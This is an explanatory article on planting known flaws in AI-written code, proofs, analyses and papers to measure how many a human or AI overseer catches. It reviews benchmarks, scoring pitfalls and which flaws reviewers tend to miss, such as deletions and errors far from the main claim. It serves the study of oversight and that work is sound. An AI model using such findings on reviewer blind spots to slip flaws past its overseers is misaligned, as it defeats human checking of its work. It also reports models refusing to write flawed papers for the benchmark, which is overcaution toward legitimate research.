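# Planting Known Flaws in AI Work to Measure How Many an Overseer Catches

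## What planting a known flaw can measure

Planting known flaws measures how well a reviewer catches mistakes. A researcher puts an error into a finished piece of work, such as a program or a proof, records its location, and gives the work to a reviewer who does not know what changed. After enough repetitions, the researcher can calculate what share of the planted errors the reviewer found. Software engineers have done this since the 1970s under the names bebugging, fault seeding and error seeding. Researchers now use it to test the people and AI systems that check AI-written work.

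Planting known flaws is most useful where nobody can grade the work directly. Suppose an AI system writes a sixty-page analysis of hospital records, and a statistician reads it for two days and approves it. We can't tell whether the statistician was right to approve it without knowing whether the analysis is sound, and the two days of reading were the best way anyone had of finding that out. A second statistician could read it too, but their agreement would be weak evidence if both tend to miss the same things.

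Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, note that AI-generated solutions are often hard for even experts in the field to verify, and that accurate labels for the errors in long reasoning take a lot of time and money to produce. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the stronger claim that reviewing the outputs of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, does not by itself reliably catch their errors. If that is right, a long record of approvals is weak evidence that the approved work is good.

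A reviewer's confidence also doesn't show whether they caught the flaws. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, which are faults with no obvious symptom. They had run generic checks when they needed evidence that would expose the particular fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which also studies people overseeing a coding agent, separately records how careful and successful people thought they had been, what they visibly did to check the agent's work, and whether they found and dealt with a defect the researchers had planted. The researchers need the planted defect to compare people's confidence with their actual success.

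### Knowing a flaw without grading the whole

The method is possible because damaging a long argument requires understanding only one step, while certifying it requires establishing that every step holds. The person who plants the flaw does not claim that the original was correct, and it may already contain other errors. They know only that the new version is worse than the original at the step they changed, because they made the change themselves.

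A change intended as a flaw can be harmless or accidentally fix an existing error, so each one needs checking before it is counted. This is far less work than grading the whole piece, because the check covers only the place that was changed.

For example, an AI might write a ten-step argument that a new bus lane shortened journeys in a town. In step 4, it reports that the average trip fell from 30 minutes to 24, or 20 percent. In step 7, it reports that trips in a neighbouring town with no bus lane shortened by 5 percent over the same months. It assumes that this much of the change would have happened anyway, so it credits the lane with 15 of the 20 percentage points. A researcher then changes the end of step 7 to credit the lane with all 20, and carries the new figure through to the conclusion in step 10.

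The researcher can know that step 7 contains the planted error without knowing whether the traffic survey in step 2 was any good or whether the neighbouring town was a sensible comparison. Step 7 contradicts the earlier reasoning because it attributes to the lane 5 points that were already set aside as change that would have happened anyway.

In this example, the argument is the *work product*. The *overseer* is whoever reviews it, whether a person, an AI system or the two working together. The rewritten step is a *planted flaw*, an error that someone introduced on purpose, recording where it is and what is wrong. Any error the AI made while writing the argument is a *natural flaw*. The version without the planted flaw is called the *clean copy*, a slightly misleading name because it may still be full of natural flaws.

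Suppose the overseer returns two complaints about the altered argument. The first, that step 7 doesn't subtract the neighbour's 5 percent, is a catch. The second is that the survey in step 2 covered too few weekdays. If that is true, the overseer has found a natural flaw; otherwise the complaint is a *false alarm*, a reported flaw that is not a flaw. Planting doesn't help decide which it is, so somebody has to check step 2.

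The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of flaws in a given set that the overseer reports. If a researcher plants one flaw in each of 40 arguments and the overseer reports 26 of the flaws, the detection rate is 65 percent. This figure means little without a count of false alarms, because an overseer who objected to every step of every argument would score 100 percent.

Clean copies guard against a related mistake. Some overseers complain about cause and effect in everything they read. If such an overseer makes the same vague objection to step 7 in the clean copy, their objection to the altered copy isn't evidence that they noticed the change. *Looks Fine to Me* includes tasks without defects for comparison. Each participant did six programming tasks in two rounds of three. Each round had one task with no defect, one with a silent defect and one with a blatant defect, in random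 order.

For a catch to count, the overseer also has to identify the right problem. Recchia and colleagues observe that most experiments on oversight methods have tested whether a judge reaches the correct yes-or-no verdict on a solution, and far fewer have tested whether the judge found the true error. In the bus-lane example, an overseer could reject the altered argument because of the weekday survey and miss the flaw in step 7. A scorer who looked only at verdicts would still mark that rejection correct.

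### The rate on the planted set, and the two numbers people want

Planting known flaws directly measures one overseer's detection rate on one set of flaws under particular conditions. Comparing these rates can show that one overseer catches more of the set than another, or that a reviewer catches fewer of the planted errors at the end of a long document than at the start.

Most people who run such a test also want to know the detection rate on natural flaws, which are the ones that cause trouble. The 65 percent applies to natural flaws only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones, and the planted set alone cannot show this. People also want to know how many flaws remain in the work that the overseer approved. That number depends on both the detection rate for natural flaws and how many there were to begin with. An overseer who misses 35 percent of them leaves 35 in a batch that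 started with 100, and 7 in a batch that started with 20.

### Why not collect natural flaws instead?

An overseer can also be tested on errors that AI systems really made, instead of planted ones. Collections of such errors exist and are valuable, but they include only errors that somebody has already caught.

For example, suppose a batch of AI-written programs contains 100 natural flaws, 60 conspicuous and 40 subtle, and the original reviewers catch nine in ten of the conspicuous ones and one in ten of the subtle ones. Their collection then has 54 + 4 = 58 known flaws, of which 93 percent are conspicuous. Give those 58 to a new overseer with exactly the same abilities. If chance determines which flaws are missed within each group, the new overseer will on average catch 0.9 × 54 + 0.1 × 4 = 49 of them, or 84 percent. The same overseer would catch an average of 58 percent of the full 100.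 Using the collection inflates the score by 26 percentage points, and this can't be detected from the collection alone because it leaves out the flaws the original reviewers missed.

Better records would reduce the problem but not remove it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log the defects in AI-generated research and engineering work, along with the kind of review each output received, how much damage each defect does, and whether it was found during review, between review and production, or after production. A defect that surfaces in production after a human review is a confirmed miss, so the log would give a minimum number of misses. It would still omit defects that nobody has noticed. A rise in the number of logged defects could also mean either that the AI's work got worse or that the reviewers got better.

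Planted flaws avoid this bias because the planter has a record of every one, whether or not anyone finds it. They are also easier to obtain. For some of their datasets, Recchia and colleagues had AI models introduce flaws into solutions. People then reviewed the results by hand, and experts sometimes improved or rewrote them. However, planted flaws reflect the planter's idea of what an error looks like.

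### Bebugging and the radar watch

The idea of planting errors to see how many a reviewer finds comes from Gerald Weinberg, an American programmer and writer. In *The psychology of computer programming*, Weinberg (1971) worried that programmers stop testing their own programs too soon because they expect them to work. He suggested a system that would insert random errors into a program under test and keep a record of them hidden from the programmer. The share of planted errors the programmer found would estimate the share of unknown errors found. Weinberg also expected programmers to be more motivated, because they would know the program contained errors that somebody else had put there.

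Weinberg called this "bebugging". The first edition of the book came out in 1971, though some accounts date it to 1970. The proposal is brief. The index published by Dorset House, which reissued the book in 1998, lists only page 248 for it, and lists the same page under "arousal" and under the training and evaluation of programmers through introduced bugs. Those entries fit a scheme meant mainly to keep programmers alert and assess their skill. Soon afterwards, Harlan Mills of IBM used seeded faults to estimate how many faults a program still contained.

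Weinberg borrowed the scheme from radar surveillance, where an operator might watch a screen for eight hours waiting for something very rare, such as an unidentified aircraft. According to Weinberg, performance tests had shown that operators needed some artificial events to stay alert, and because the system controlled those events, it could also score each operator on them. Later accounts identify the source as SAGE, the American air-defence network.

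The false signals addressed a real decline in observers' attention over time. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on sustained attention, traces the field to the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more signals as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the effect with a simulated radar display. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

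Naka and Ward (2000), in *Distant Early Warning Line Radars*, describe how operators at an air-defence site in North Truro, Massachusetts, were missing many targets in the early 1950s. Psychologists suspected that the operators were falling asleep about 20 minutes into the watch. In a test, a person in a small dark room had to press a button whenever a voltmeter needle jumped to the middle of its range. The needle jumped about 60 times an hour, far more often than a bomber would appear, yet after 20 minutes people were missing 40 percent of the jumps. The researchers then added a small light that came on occasionally, which the operator had to acknowledge. The light broke up the watch and showed whether the operator was awake, but it could not measure how well the operator detected targets, which a false blip on the screen could.

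Whether artificial signals improve detection seems to depend on how closely they resemble real ones. Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, ran 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees who watched a ring of lamps for one that failed to light. One experiment added false signals that looked or sounded different from the true ones. The most effective measures were rest periods, supervision and having people watch together, and the false signals were not among them.

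More recent experiments used artificial targets that matched the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among L shapes. In the basic condition, 10 percent of 250 displays contained a T. In the others, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays, either all or half of them with a T, and told the students afterwards whether a T had been there. The students then found more of the T's in the original 250 displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent throughout. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection often declines over a watch because people become less willing to say they saw something, even though they see as well as before. Extra targets could therefore raise detection just by making people more willing to report one, but the low false alarm rate shows that did not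 happen here.

In another experiment, people searched for two different letters, one of which appeared more often in the added displays. The benefit appeared for the letter they had seen more often. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the added targets drew attention to items that shared their features, as people inspected no more of the display than before.

This complicates using planted flaws to measure detection. Adding fifty T's raises the share of displays with a target from 10 percent to 25 percent, and people search better when targets are common. A detection rate measured while planted flaws are frequent may therefore overstate how many flaws the overseer would catch when flaws are rarer, and may overstate it most for the kind of flaw the researcher planted. These results come from people scanning simple images, so how far they apply to someone reading a proof, let alone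 to an AI reviewer, is an open question.

Of the schemes in use today, threat image projection at airports is the most similar to the radar scheme. It inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, tells screeners that the threat was fictitious once they spot it, and keeps a running score. Becker and colleagues report that screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. However, some screeners can tell that an image is artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a study in which screeners rated 600 of these images for visual artefacts and implausible scenes, such as a weapon placed where it would be so easy to find that no terrorist would put it there. A screener who learns to recognise artificial images can score well without being any better at finding real weapons.

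In the original proposal, Weinberg acknowledged a version of this difficulty, which was that nobody could imitate a real bug as well as a radar system could imitate a real aircraft.

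## How flaws are written into code, proofs, analyses and arguments

Weinberg doubted that anyone could imitate a real bug well, and the quality of an imitation depends partly on the method. People can write the flaw by hand, apply a fixed rule such as swapping a plus for a minus, have a language model write it, or delete something the reader needs. These methods differ greatly in cost, and each tends to produce a different kind of flaw.

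### Four ways of making a flaw

Writing flaws by hand is slow but gives the person planting them the most control. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took from January to April 2026 to produce 48 altered solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, but they could choose what each error was and how many marks should be deducted for it. OpenAI also had people insert bugs by hand to train CriticGPT, a model that criticises code.

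Fixed rules cost almost nothing to apply. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, built a tool that puts bugs into real Python projects so that AI coding agents can practise fixing them. Its rule-based method breaks a function down into its grammatical parts and makes random changes, such as removing a condition or swapping an operator. The tool then runs the project's tests and keeps the bug only if a test that used to pass now fails. The other methods in this table use a language model:

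| Method | Cost per attempt | Attempts that broke a test | Lines changed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.00¢ | 40.2% | 5 |
| Model adds a bug to a function | 0.38¢ | 56.0% | 3 |
| Model rewrites a function from its description | 3.93¢ | 35.0% | 24 |
| Model undoes an earlier change to the project | 5.53¢ | 33.8% | 14 |

If an attempt to plant a bug breaks no test, the code may still be correct, or it may have a bug that the tests don't cover. When a model rewrites a function from its description, any bug it introduces is accidental, because nobody asked for one. Such bugs are natural flaws, but a working version of the function also exists, which is useful for comparison.

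Planting bugs in code still takes little computation. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) measures this in tokens, the chunks of text that language models read and write. A model used between 4,460 and 10,230 tokens per bug when asked to add one, and between 34,920 and 62,820 when asked to rewrite code. A new method that starts from bugs programmers fixed in the past used 17,450.

Both tools produce practice material for coding agents, which requires bugs that a test can detect. Such bugs are less suitable for measuring an overseer, because an overseer that can run the same tests will find every one. The set also leaves out the bugs that the tests miss, which are the ones that most need a reviewer. A planter could instead keep bugs that the visible tests miss but a hidden test catches.

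Research papers have no test suite, so planting errors in them by machine takes more steps. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a program to find places where an error could go, such as equations, proofs and descriptions of experiments. Gemini 3 Flash Preview chose among these places and wrote the errors. A second program dropped edits that changed nothing, overlapped or broke the formatting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected edits that looked like typos or were not errors. This put 3,365 errors into 74 papers from eight fields, with a median of 46 per paper.

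A team would struggle to write that many flaws by hand, but the set reflects the tendencies of the model that wrote it. Given a choice, Gemini altered 44 percent of the longest equations in a batch of candidates and 22 percent of the shortest. It also flipped an operator or a sign more often than it introduced a calculation mistake. One of the researchers checked 40 of the surviving edits and judged 33 to be valid errors.

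Some flaws are made by deleting text, because inserted errors can be too easy to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) wanted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but AI models quickly found those in the first batch. Litvak made harder ones by deleting a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis (a pooling of results from many studies) required, and the sentence explaining how another paper's main measure was calculated. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions.

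A deletion is hard to spot because every remaining sentence can be true, so the reader has to know what ought to be there. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) compares deletions with rewrites, using an AI assessor that checks whether a study has met the conditions for claiming that a policy caused an effect. The planted flaws were 22 rewrites and 11 deletions. Running on GPT-4o, an older model, the assessor caught between 86 and 91 percent of the rewrites but 45 percent of the deletions. When it missed a deletion, it answered "unknown" instead of approving the study. A person who followed up every "unknown" might still find the missing text, so the low figure partly depends on counting that answer as a miss.

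### A program, a proof, an analysis and an argument

Suppose a shop's program gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more, using the line `if total >= 50`. A fixed rule could change this to `if total > 50`. The program would then charge for delivery on orders of exactly £50 but treat all others as before, so tests with orders of £20 and £80 would still pass. A person or a language model could plant a flaw that depends on what the program is for, such as checking the total before any discount when the shop's policy refers to the total after it.

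Removing one condition can be enough to introduce a flaw into a proof. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a theorem that a continuous function on a compact set is bounded, meaning that its values stay between two fixed numbers. On the number line, a compact set is limited in extent and includes its edges, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. The altered version omits the requirement that the set be compact and states that any continuous function is bounded. This is false because 1/*x* is continuous between 0 and 1 if the endpoints are left out, but it grows without limit as *x* approaches 0.

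*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) describes a similar method for altering real proofs. A language model is prompted to make a single change to one line so that it becomes "incorrect but still mathematically sensible". The changes include replacing "closed interval" with "open interval" and "*n* = *m*" with "*n* > *m*". The theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval is bounded becomes false for an open interval, which lacks the endpoints. The same switch does no harm in a line that only needs the function to be continuous at the midpoint. The planter therefore has to check how the proof uses the line.

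In a data analysis, the planter can also make the code disagree with the written account. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes seven copies of one project, each with a different planted error. The original statistical model adjusted for latitude, and the project's paper described the adjustment. One altered copy drops the adjustment from the code but keeps the description in the paper, so an overseer who reads only the paper cannot notice the error.

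The seven errors ranged from a broken cross-reference to a script that generated random numbers and presented them as downloaded data. Seven AI graders gave the original an average mark of 95 percent. With the fabricated data, the average fell to 14 percent, as six graders gave zero and one gave full marks. None of the other errors had a substantial effect on the marks, including the missing adjustment and a causal claim based only on an association. The marks don't measure how many errors the graders caught, since a grader could notice an error and decide it was minor.

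One way to plant a flaw in an argument is to overstate the conclusion and leave the evidence unchanged. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts by finding and replacing short passages. In one example, "performs comparably to prior methods" became "consistently surpasses all prior methods". The contradicting results stayed in the manuscript, so a careful reader could catch the error. Other edits reversed a trend, such as by saying that accuracy "degrades" with depth when the tables show it improving. The two AI reviewers, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught none of the reversed trends when asked for an ordinary review.

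### Altering proofs to a marking scheme

When a correct solution is available, a planter can control precisely how serious an error is. Ospanov and colleagues did this to produce 48 olympiad solutions. They started from a correct solution and its marking scheme, drew a target grade between 0 and 7 at random, and introduced errors meant to lower the grade to that target. A gap in a fundamental step lost more points because later steps depended on it. Two annotators independently checked the grades.

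They also automated the process with Claude Opus 4.6. The model received the correct solution, the marking scheme, a target score for each part and one example by a human author. After it wrote a flawed proof, the same model, given a separate prompt, checked whether the errors matched the target and suggested revisions. These rounds continued until the proof passed two checks in a row or had been through five rounds.

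The researchers then had other language models grade both sets. They measured agreement with the reference grades on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. On average, the models scored 0.07 lower on the handmade set, which the researchers took as a sign that it was harder. Another possible reason is that language models agree more with a language model's grades, since people had set the reference grades for the handmade proofs, while the reference grades for the others were Claude's own target grades.

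Agreement on grades for the handmade set was below 0.70 for models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, even when they were given the correct solution and marking scheme, compared with 0.76 for the two human annotators. These figures do not show what share of the planted errors the models found.

### When software checks the proof

Some mathematicians and AI systems write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests AI judges on incorrect Lean proofs. Some of these proofs contain small changes, such as a different variable, natural numbers in place of integers, or the wrong one of two similar hypotheses. Others include comments that defend the faulty reasoning, which tests whether a confident explanation sways the judge.

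Flaws that break a Lean proof can test an overseer who has to work without the checker, but an overseer who can run Lean will find out at once that the proof fails. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so an error meant to get past Lean has to be in the statement.

For example, a mathematician might want to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The formal statement should be that for every number *N*, there is a prime larger than *N*. A planter changes "for every" to "for some". The new statement is true because 2 is a prime larger than 1, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it. If the English heading is still "There are infinitely many primes", only an overseer who compares the heading with the formal statement will notice the flaw.

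Changing the type of number can have the same effect. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement that *a* − *b* is never negative is false for integers, but Lean will accept it if the type is changed to natural numbers, and the formula will look the same.

### How FLAWS breaks a paper's claims

New research has no marking schemes like those for olympiad problems. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead aimed its errors at each paper's own claims. It started with 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, because peer-reviewed papers should already contain fewer errors and recent ones are less likely to be in a model's training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 worked through the papers separately.

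The model first listed the paper's main claims that could be proved false. For each one, it wrote an error that would undermine the claim, changing several passages if necessary to keep the paper coherent. The instructions asked for mistakes that the paper's authors might have made and that a reader could detect from the text, but that a master's student would not easily spot. The models occasionally refused to write false science, and the researchers dropped those cases.

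A fresh copy of the same model then removed invalid errors, such as edits that announced a mistake or only drew attention to a weakness the paper already had. Almost all the errors passed this check.

The researchers next removed easy errors in two ways. They discarded any error that the model estimated an AI reviewer would find at least about 20 percent of the time. They then put each remaining error into its paper, told another fresh copy of the model that someone had tried to break a claim, and discarded the error if that copy could find it. Finally, they compiled the papers into PDFs and picked one error at random for each paper that still had any.

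| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After removing invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After removing easy errors | 1,560 (39%) | 632 (7%) |
| In papers that compiled | 1,287 | 468 |
| One per paper | 448 | 265 |

The result is 713 test papers, each with one planted error. They were made from 623 originals, so some originals appear more than once with different errors.

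One of the papers is about reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's work. It concludes that such a group could escape detection and still be assigned up to 30 percent of the papers it wanted. In the original method, a bid doubles a reviewer's matching score for a paper. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds 0.1 instead. For a reviewer with a typical text similarity of 0.52, a bid used to raise the score from 0.26 to 0.52, and now raises it only to 0.36. Bids that weak would often fail to secure the assignment, so the method no longer supports the 30 percent figure. To notice this, a reader has to work out how the formula affects the assignments. Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the altered paper and quoted four passages, none of which was the formula. Grok 4 quoted seven, and the formula was the sixth.

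To score a review, Xi and colleagues let each model quote up to ten passages, most serious first, and give it credit if any of them matches a passage that the error affects. In the collusion paper, the affected passages include the sentences reporting the 30 percent result. A model could therefore get credit for quoting this headline finding while objecting to something unrelated, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

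Graduate-level researchers checked a sample of 58 errors and judged 57 of them valid. The other was impossible to identify from the paper alone. The researchers also judged independently whether the models had found the errors, and the automatic scoring matched their verdict in 246 of the 253 cases where the two annotators agreed with each other.

GPT 5 was the best reviewer in late 2025, finding 39.1 percent of the errors when allowed ten passages and 9.0 percent when allowed one. With ten passages allowed, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 came second with 35.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 19.8 percent. Some of the difference arises because GPT 5 typically quoted nine passages and Gemini four. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores do not show what AI reviewers can do now.

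### How much of the score comes from the filter

The low scores also depend on the decision to discard easy errors. GPT 5 found 44.0 percent of the Gemini-written errors in the final set, but the filters had already removed about 61 percent of the errors Gemini wrote. If GPT 5 would have caught 90 percent of the discarded errors, a figure nobody measured, its detection rate on everything Gemini wrote would be 0.39 × 44 + 0.61 × 90, or about 72 percent.

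This makes it hard to compare scores from different sets. Nguyen and colleagues removed typos but did not discard errors for being easy to find. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8 percent of their errors from a single prompt, and 71.6 percent with OpenAIReview, software that has the model check a paper passage by passage. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT 5, but the errors, filtering and scoring also differ, so the gap between 39.1 and 71.6 percent does not measure progress. Litvak also filtered for difficulty, informally, by replacing the first batch after it proved too easy for models.

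Results can also mislead when the model that filtered the errors is a reviewer. GPT 5 found 30.9 percent of the errors it had written itself, against 44.0 percent of those Gemini had written. The gap may reflect the filter, which had already removed the GPT 5 errors that GPT 5 could detect, rather than a particular difficulty with its own mistakes. GPT 5 still found some of the remaining errors because a model's answers vary between attempts, and because the final test used PDFs instead of source files and matched passages more leniently.

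The other reviewers' scores complicate this explanation. DeepSeek, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 wrote none of the errors, yet they scored between 26 and 38 percent lower on GPT 5's errors than on Gemini's. GPT 5 itself scored 30 percent lower, so there is no obvious extra penalty for reviewing errors it had filtered. The penalty may have been small, or it may have been offset by GPT 5 being good at recognising the kind of error it writes. The scores are not enough to tell which is true, so a model's result on errors it has filtered is not a fair measure of its ability. Xi and colleagues left such results out when they ranked the models.

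Using a third model as the filter would help only partly. It would still remove the errors most likely to be caught by any reviewer that notices the same things as the filter, such as another model from the same company.

### Setting difficulty in advance

A planter can avoid this problem by controlling features of the flaw that are known before review, such as its distance from the main claim. In the bus-lane argument, an error in step 10 changes the conclusion itself, which every reader will examine. An error in the step 2 traffic survey affects the conclusion only through several other steps. The planter can count these steps, plant errors at different distances and report a detection rate for each distance.

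Some evidence suggests that the location of an error affects how likely an overseer is to catch it. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers, each with one error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. AI-Scientist-v2, a reviewing system running on Qwen3.5-397B, caught 27 percent of the errors in conclusions, 26 percent in results and 9 percent in findings. ProReviewer itself, running on a much smaller model, caught between 24 and 29 percent in each location. The effect of location may therefore depend on the overseer.

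The distance between the flaw and the evidence against it can also vary. One of Alharbi's examples changes a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times near the start of a paper and leaves the correct value in the results. The planter could put the two numbers in neighbouring sentences or twenty pages apart. For nine of Alharbi's errors, the only evidence against them was in a figure, so a reviewer had to look at the image.

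A flaw can still be hard to catch when the distance is short. Nguyen and colleagues classed flipped signs and altered subscripts as errors that a reader can catch within a single equation. GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview caught 47.3 percent of these, compared with 85.2 percent of errors in the design or interpretation of experiments. A wrong sign may be hard to notice among thousands of symbols, even if it is easy to confirm once found.

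The length of the work also affects how hard a flaw is to find. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* reports that models became much worse at detecting a single altered line as proofs got longer, although the data were noisy. Researchers can also grade errors by how obvious they are, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does with its subtle, clear and blatant versions, but a subtle citation error may not be as hard to find as a subtle mathematical one.

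With any of these methods, the planter can keep the easy flaws and report them separately. But the planter can also make a flaw too hard for anyone to find. Suppose the planter changes the neighbouring town's figure from 5 percent to zero wherever it appears in the bus-lane argument, and credits the lane with the full 20. The arithmetic is now consistent, and an overseer who has only the text cannot tell that the figure is false.

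## Checking that each planted change is a real flaw

A planter can record a harmless change as a flaw. An overseer who rightly passes over it is then scored as having missed a flaw. A change may also do harm for a different reason than the planter recorded, or the original work may already contain a flaw, which the overseer reports instead of the planted one.

### Changes that do no harm

Software engineers know this problem from mutation testing. They make *mutants*, which are copies of a program with one small artificial change each, and count how many of them the program's tests notice. An *equivalent mutant* behaves exactly like the original, so no test can expose it. For example, this four-line program returns the larger of two whole numbers:

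```
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return b
```

Changing `>` to `>=` only affects what the program does when the numbers are equal. The new program then returns `a` instead of `b`, which is the same number. In the shop's program, swapping the same two symbols made customers pay for delivery on orders of exactly £50. The planter can't tell a harmless swap from a real flaw without looking at what the rest of the program does.

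No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, because program equivalence is undecidable, as Panichella and Liem (2021) note in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* Suppose such a procedure existed. For any program, we could write a second one that runs it and then prints "1", and a mutant of the second that prints "2" instead. The mutant is equivalent exactly when the first program never finishes, because only then does neither version reach its last line. The procedure would therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do.

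Many individual cases are still easy to settle, and checking them matters because equivalent mutants are common. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates that 4 to 39 percent of all mutants are equivalent. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, had the language model Llama 3.1 70B plant privacy bugs in the code of Meta's apps. Of the 381 altered programs they examined that still passed the existing tests, 137 (36 percent) were equivalent. In 93 cases the model had only added a comment, such as one saying that the code no longer checked whether a user was inactive.

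The share is high partly because equivalent mutants always pass the tests, while the tests filter out many harmful ones. Anyone who keeps only the planted changes that pass the visible tests should therefore expect many of them to be harmless.

### Using language models to find harmless changes

Foster and colleagues also asked Llama whether each pair of programs would always do the same thing. With "unsure" counted as a yes, Llama found 47 percent of the equivalent mutants, and 79 percent of those it picked out were equivalent. These figures rose to 96 and 95 percent when simple software first stripped out added comments and removed identical copies. The improvement is weak evidence of Llama's ability to judge hard cases, because there were few of them. The person checking by hand had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of the 381.

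They also counted a change as real if it altered any intermediate value, even one that never affects the program's output. This standard suited their purpose of generating tests for small units of code, but it is too loose for testing an overseer, who may be right to ignore a change that doesn't affect the output.

Shu and colleagues tested 13 older language models, none more recent than Qwen2.5-Coder. The scores for CodeT5+ with a small classifier trained on top work out to 128 of 249 equivalent Java mutants found and no harmful mutants mislabelled. A planter using this model would have discarded about half of the harmless changes without losing any real flaws. The study's best model, which the researchers had trained further on the task, did somewhat better.

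Current models can often prove that two programs are equivalent. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small, unfamiliar programming languages. The models had to write proofs that software could check, though they could leave some steps for an automatic solver to confirm. GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded on 94 percent of the pairs at the first attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 54.5 percent, which rose to 97.5 percent when it could revise its proofs using feedback from the checker.

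Asking a model for its opinion is less reliable than asking for a proof. When Wang and colleagues showed the models single steps from their own proofs, the models accepted 27 of the 411 steps that the solver had refuted. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) likewise calls simply asking a model whether two programs are equivalent a weak test, and its system can answer "unclear".

A checked proof that the original and changed programs are equivalent is a reason to discard the change, and an input on which they behave differently shows that the change has an effect. Sometimes the person planting flaws will find neither, so they need a third answer, "unknown". In that case, the safest course is to leave the change out.

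Even a change that has an effect may not be a flaw. If the shop's policy were free delivery on orders *over* £50, the original `>=` would be a natural flaw, and changing it to `>` would fix it. The planter therefore has to know what the program is supposed to do. Panichella and Liem point out that for trained machine-learning models, nobody can say how close the original is to the intended behaviour.

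### The effect on the measured rate

Suppose that a share *e* of the planted changes are harmless. The overseer catches a share *d* of the real flaws, which is the true detection rate, and objects to a harmless change with probability *a*. A researcher who believes that every change is a flaw will measure a rate of

(1 − *e*)*d* + *ea*

If 10 percent of the planted changes are harmless, and the overseer catches 90 percent of the real flaws and never objects to a harmless change, the measured catch rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81. The overseer appears to miss 19 percent of flaws but actually misses 10 percent. A perfect overseer would score 90 percent on this set.

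Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second overseer catches only 85 percent of the real flaws but complains about anything unusual, and so objects to 80 percent of the harmless changes. Its measured catch rate is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.845. It scores higher than the first overseer because the researcher counts its false alarms as catches.

A researcher who can estimate *e* and *a* can correct the measured rate by subtracting *ea* and dividing the result by 1 − *e*. In the hand check of 40 planted errors by Nguyen and colleagues, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview had a measured rate of 71.6 percent on their set. If it never objected to a harmless edit, and the sample is representative, its true rate was about 75 percent counting only the two non-errors as harmless, or 87 percent counting all seven. The correction is rough, because seven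 out of 40 is compatible with a true share between about 9 and 32 percent.

A researcher must not treat a planted change as harmless just because the overseer missed it. If an overseer catches 70 of 100 planted changes and the researcher dismisses the other 30 as harmless, the detection rate becomes 100 percent. Any overseer that caught at least one change would get the same score. *Bounded Loops* (2026) makes this argument about automated software checks, and says that someone should instead compare each mutant (a copy of the program with a planted change) with the specification.

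A milder version of the mistake is to recheck only the misses. This removes the harmless changes that the overseer ignored but keeps the ones it objected to, so the measured catch rate comes out too high. It is better to check every change, or a random sample, before the review starts.

### Wrong explanations and flaws already in the original

Sometimes the planter introduces a real flaw but misdescribes it. In the bus-lane argument, suppose a planter changes the new journey time in step 4 from 24 minutes to 25. The argument still reports a 20 percent fall from 30 minutes, so the planter records the flaw as a wrong percentage. But if the survey in step 2 gives the journey time as 24 minutes, the percentage is correct and the actual error is the journey time in step 4. An overseer who points this out has described the flaw more accurately than the planter, but a scorer who follows the planter's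 record will count it as a miss.

Flaws already in the original work cause two kinds of scoring error. The scorer may count a correct report of one of these flaws as a false alarm. If the overseer can make only a few complaints, or has to name the first error, they may also report one of these flaws instead of the planted one and be scored as missing it.

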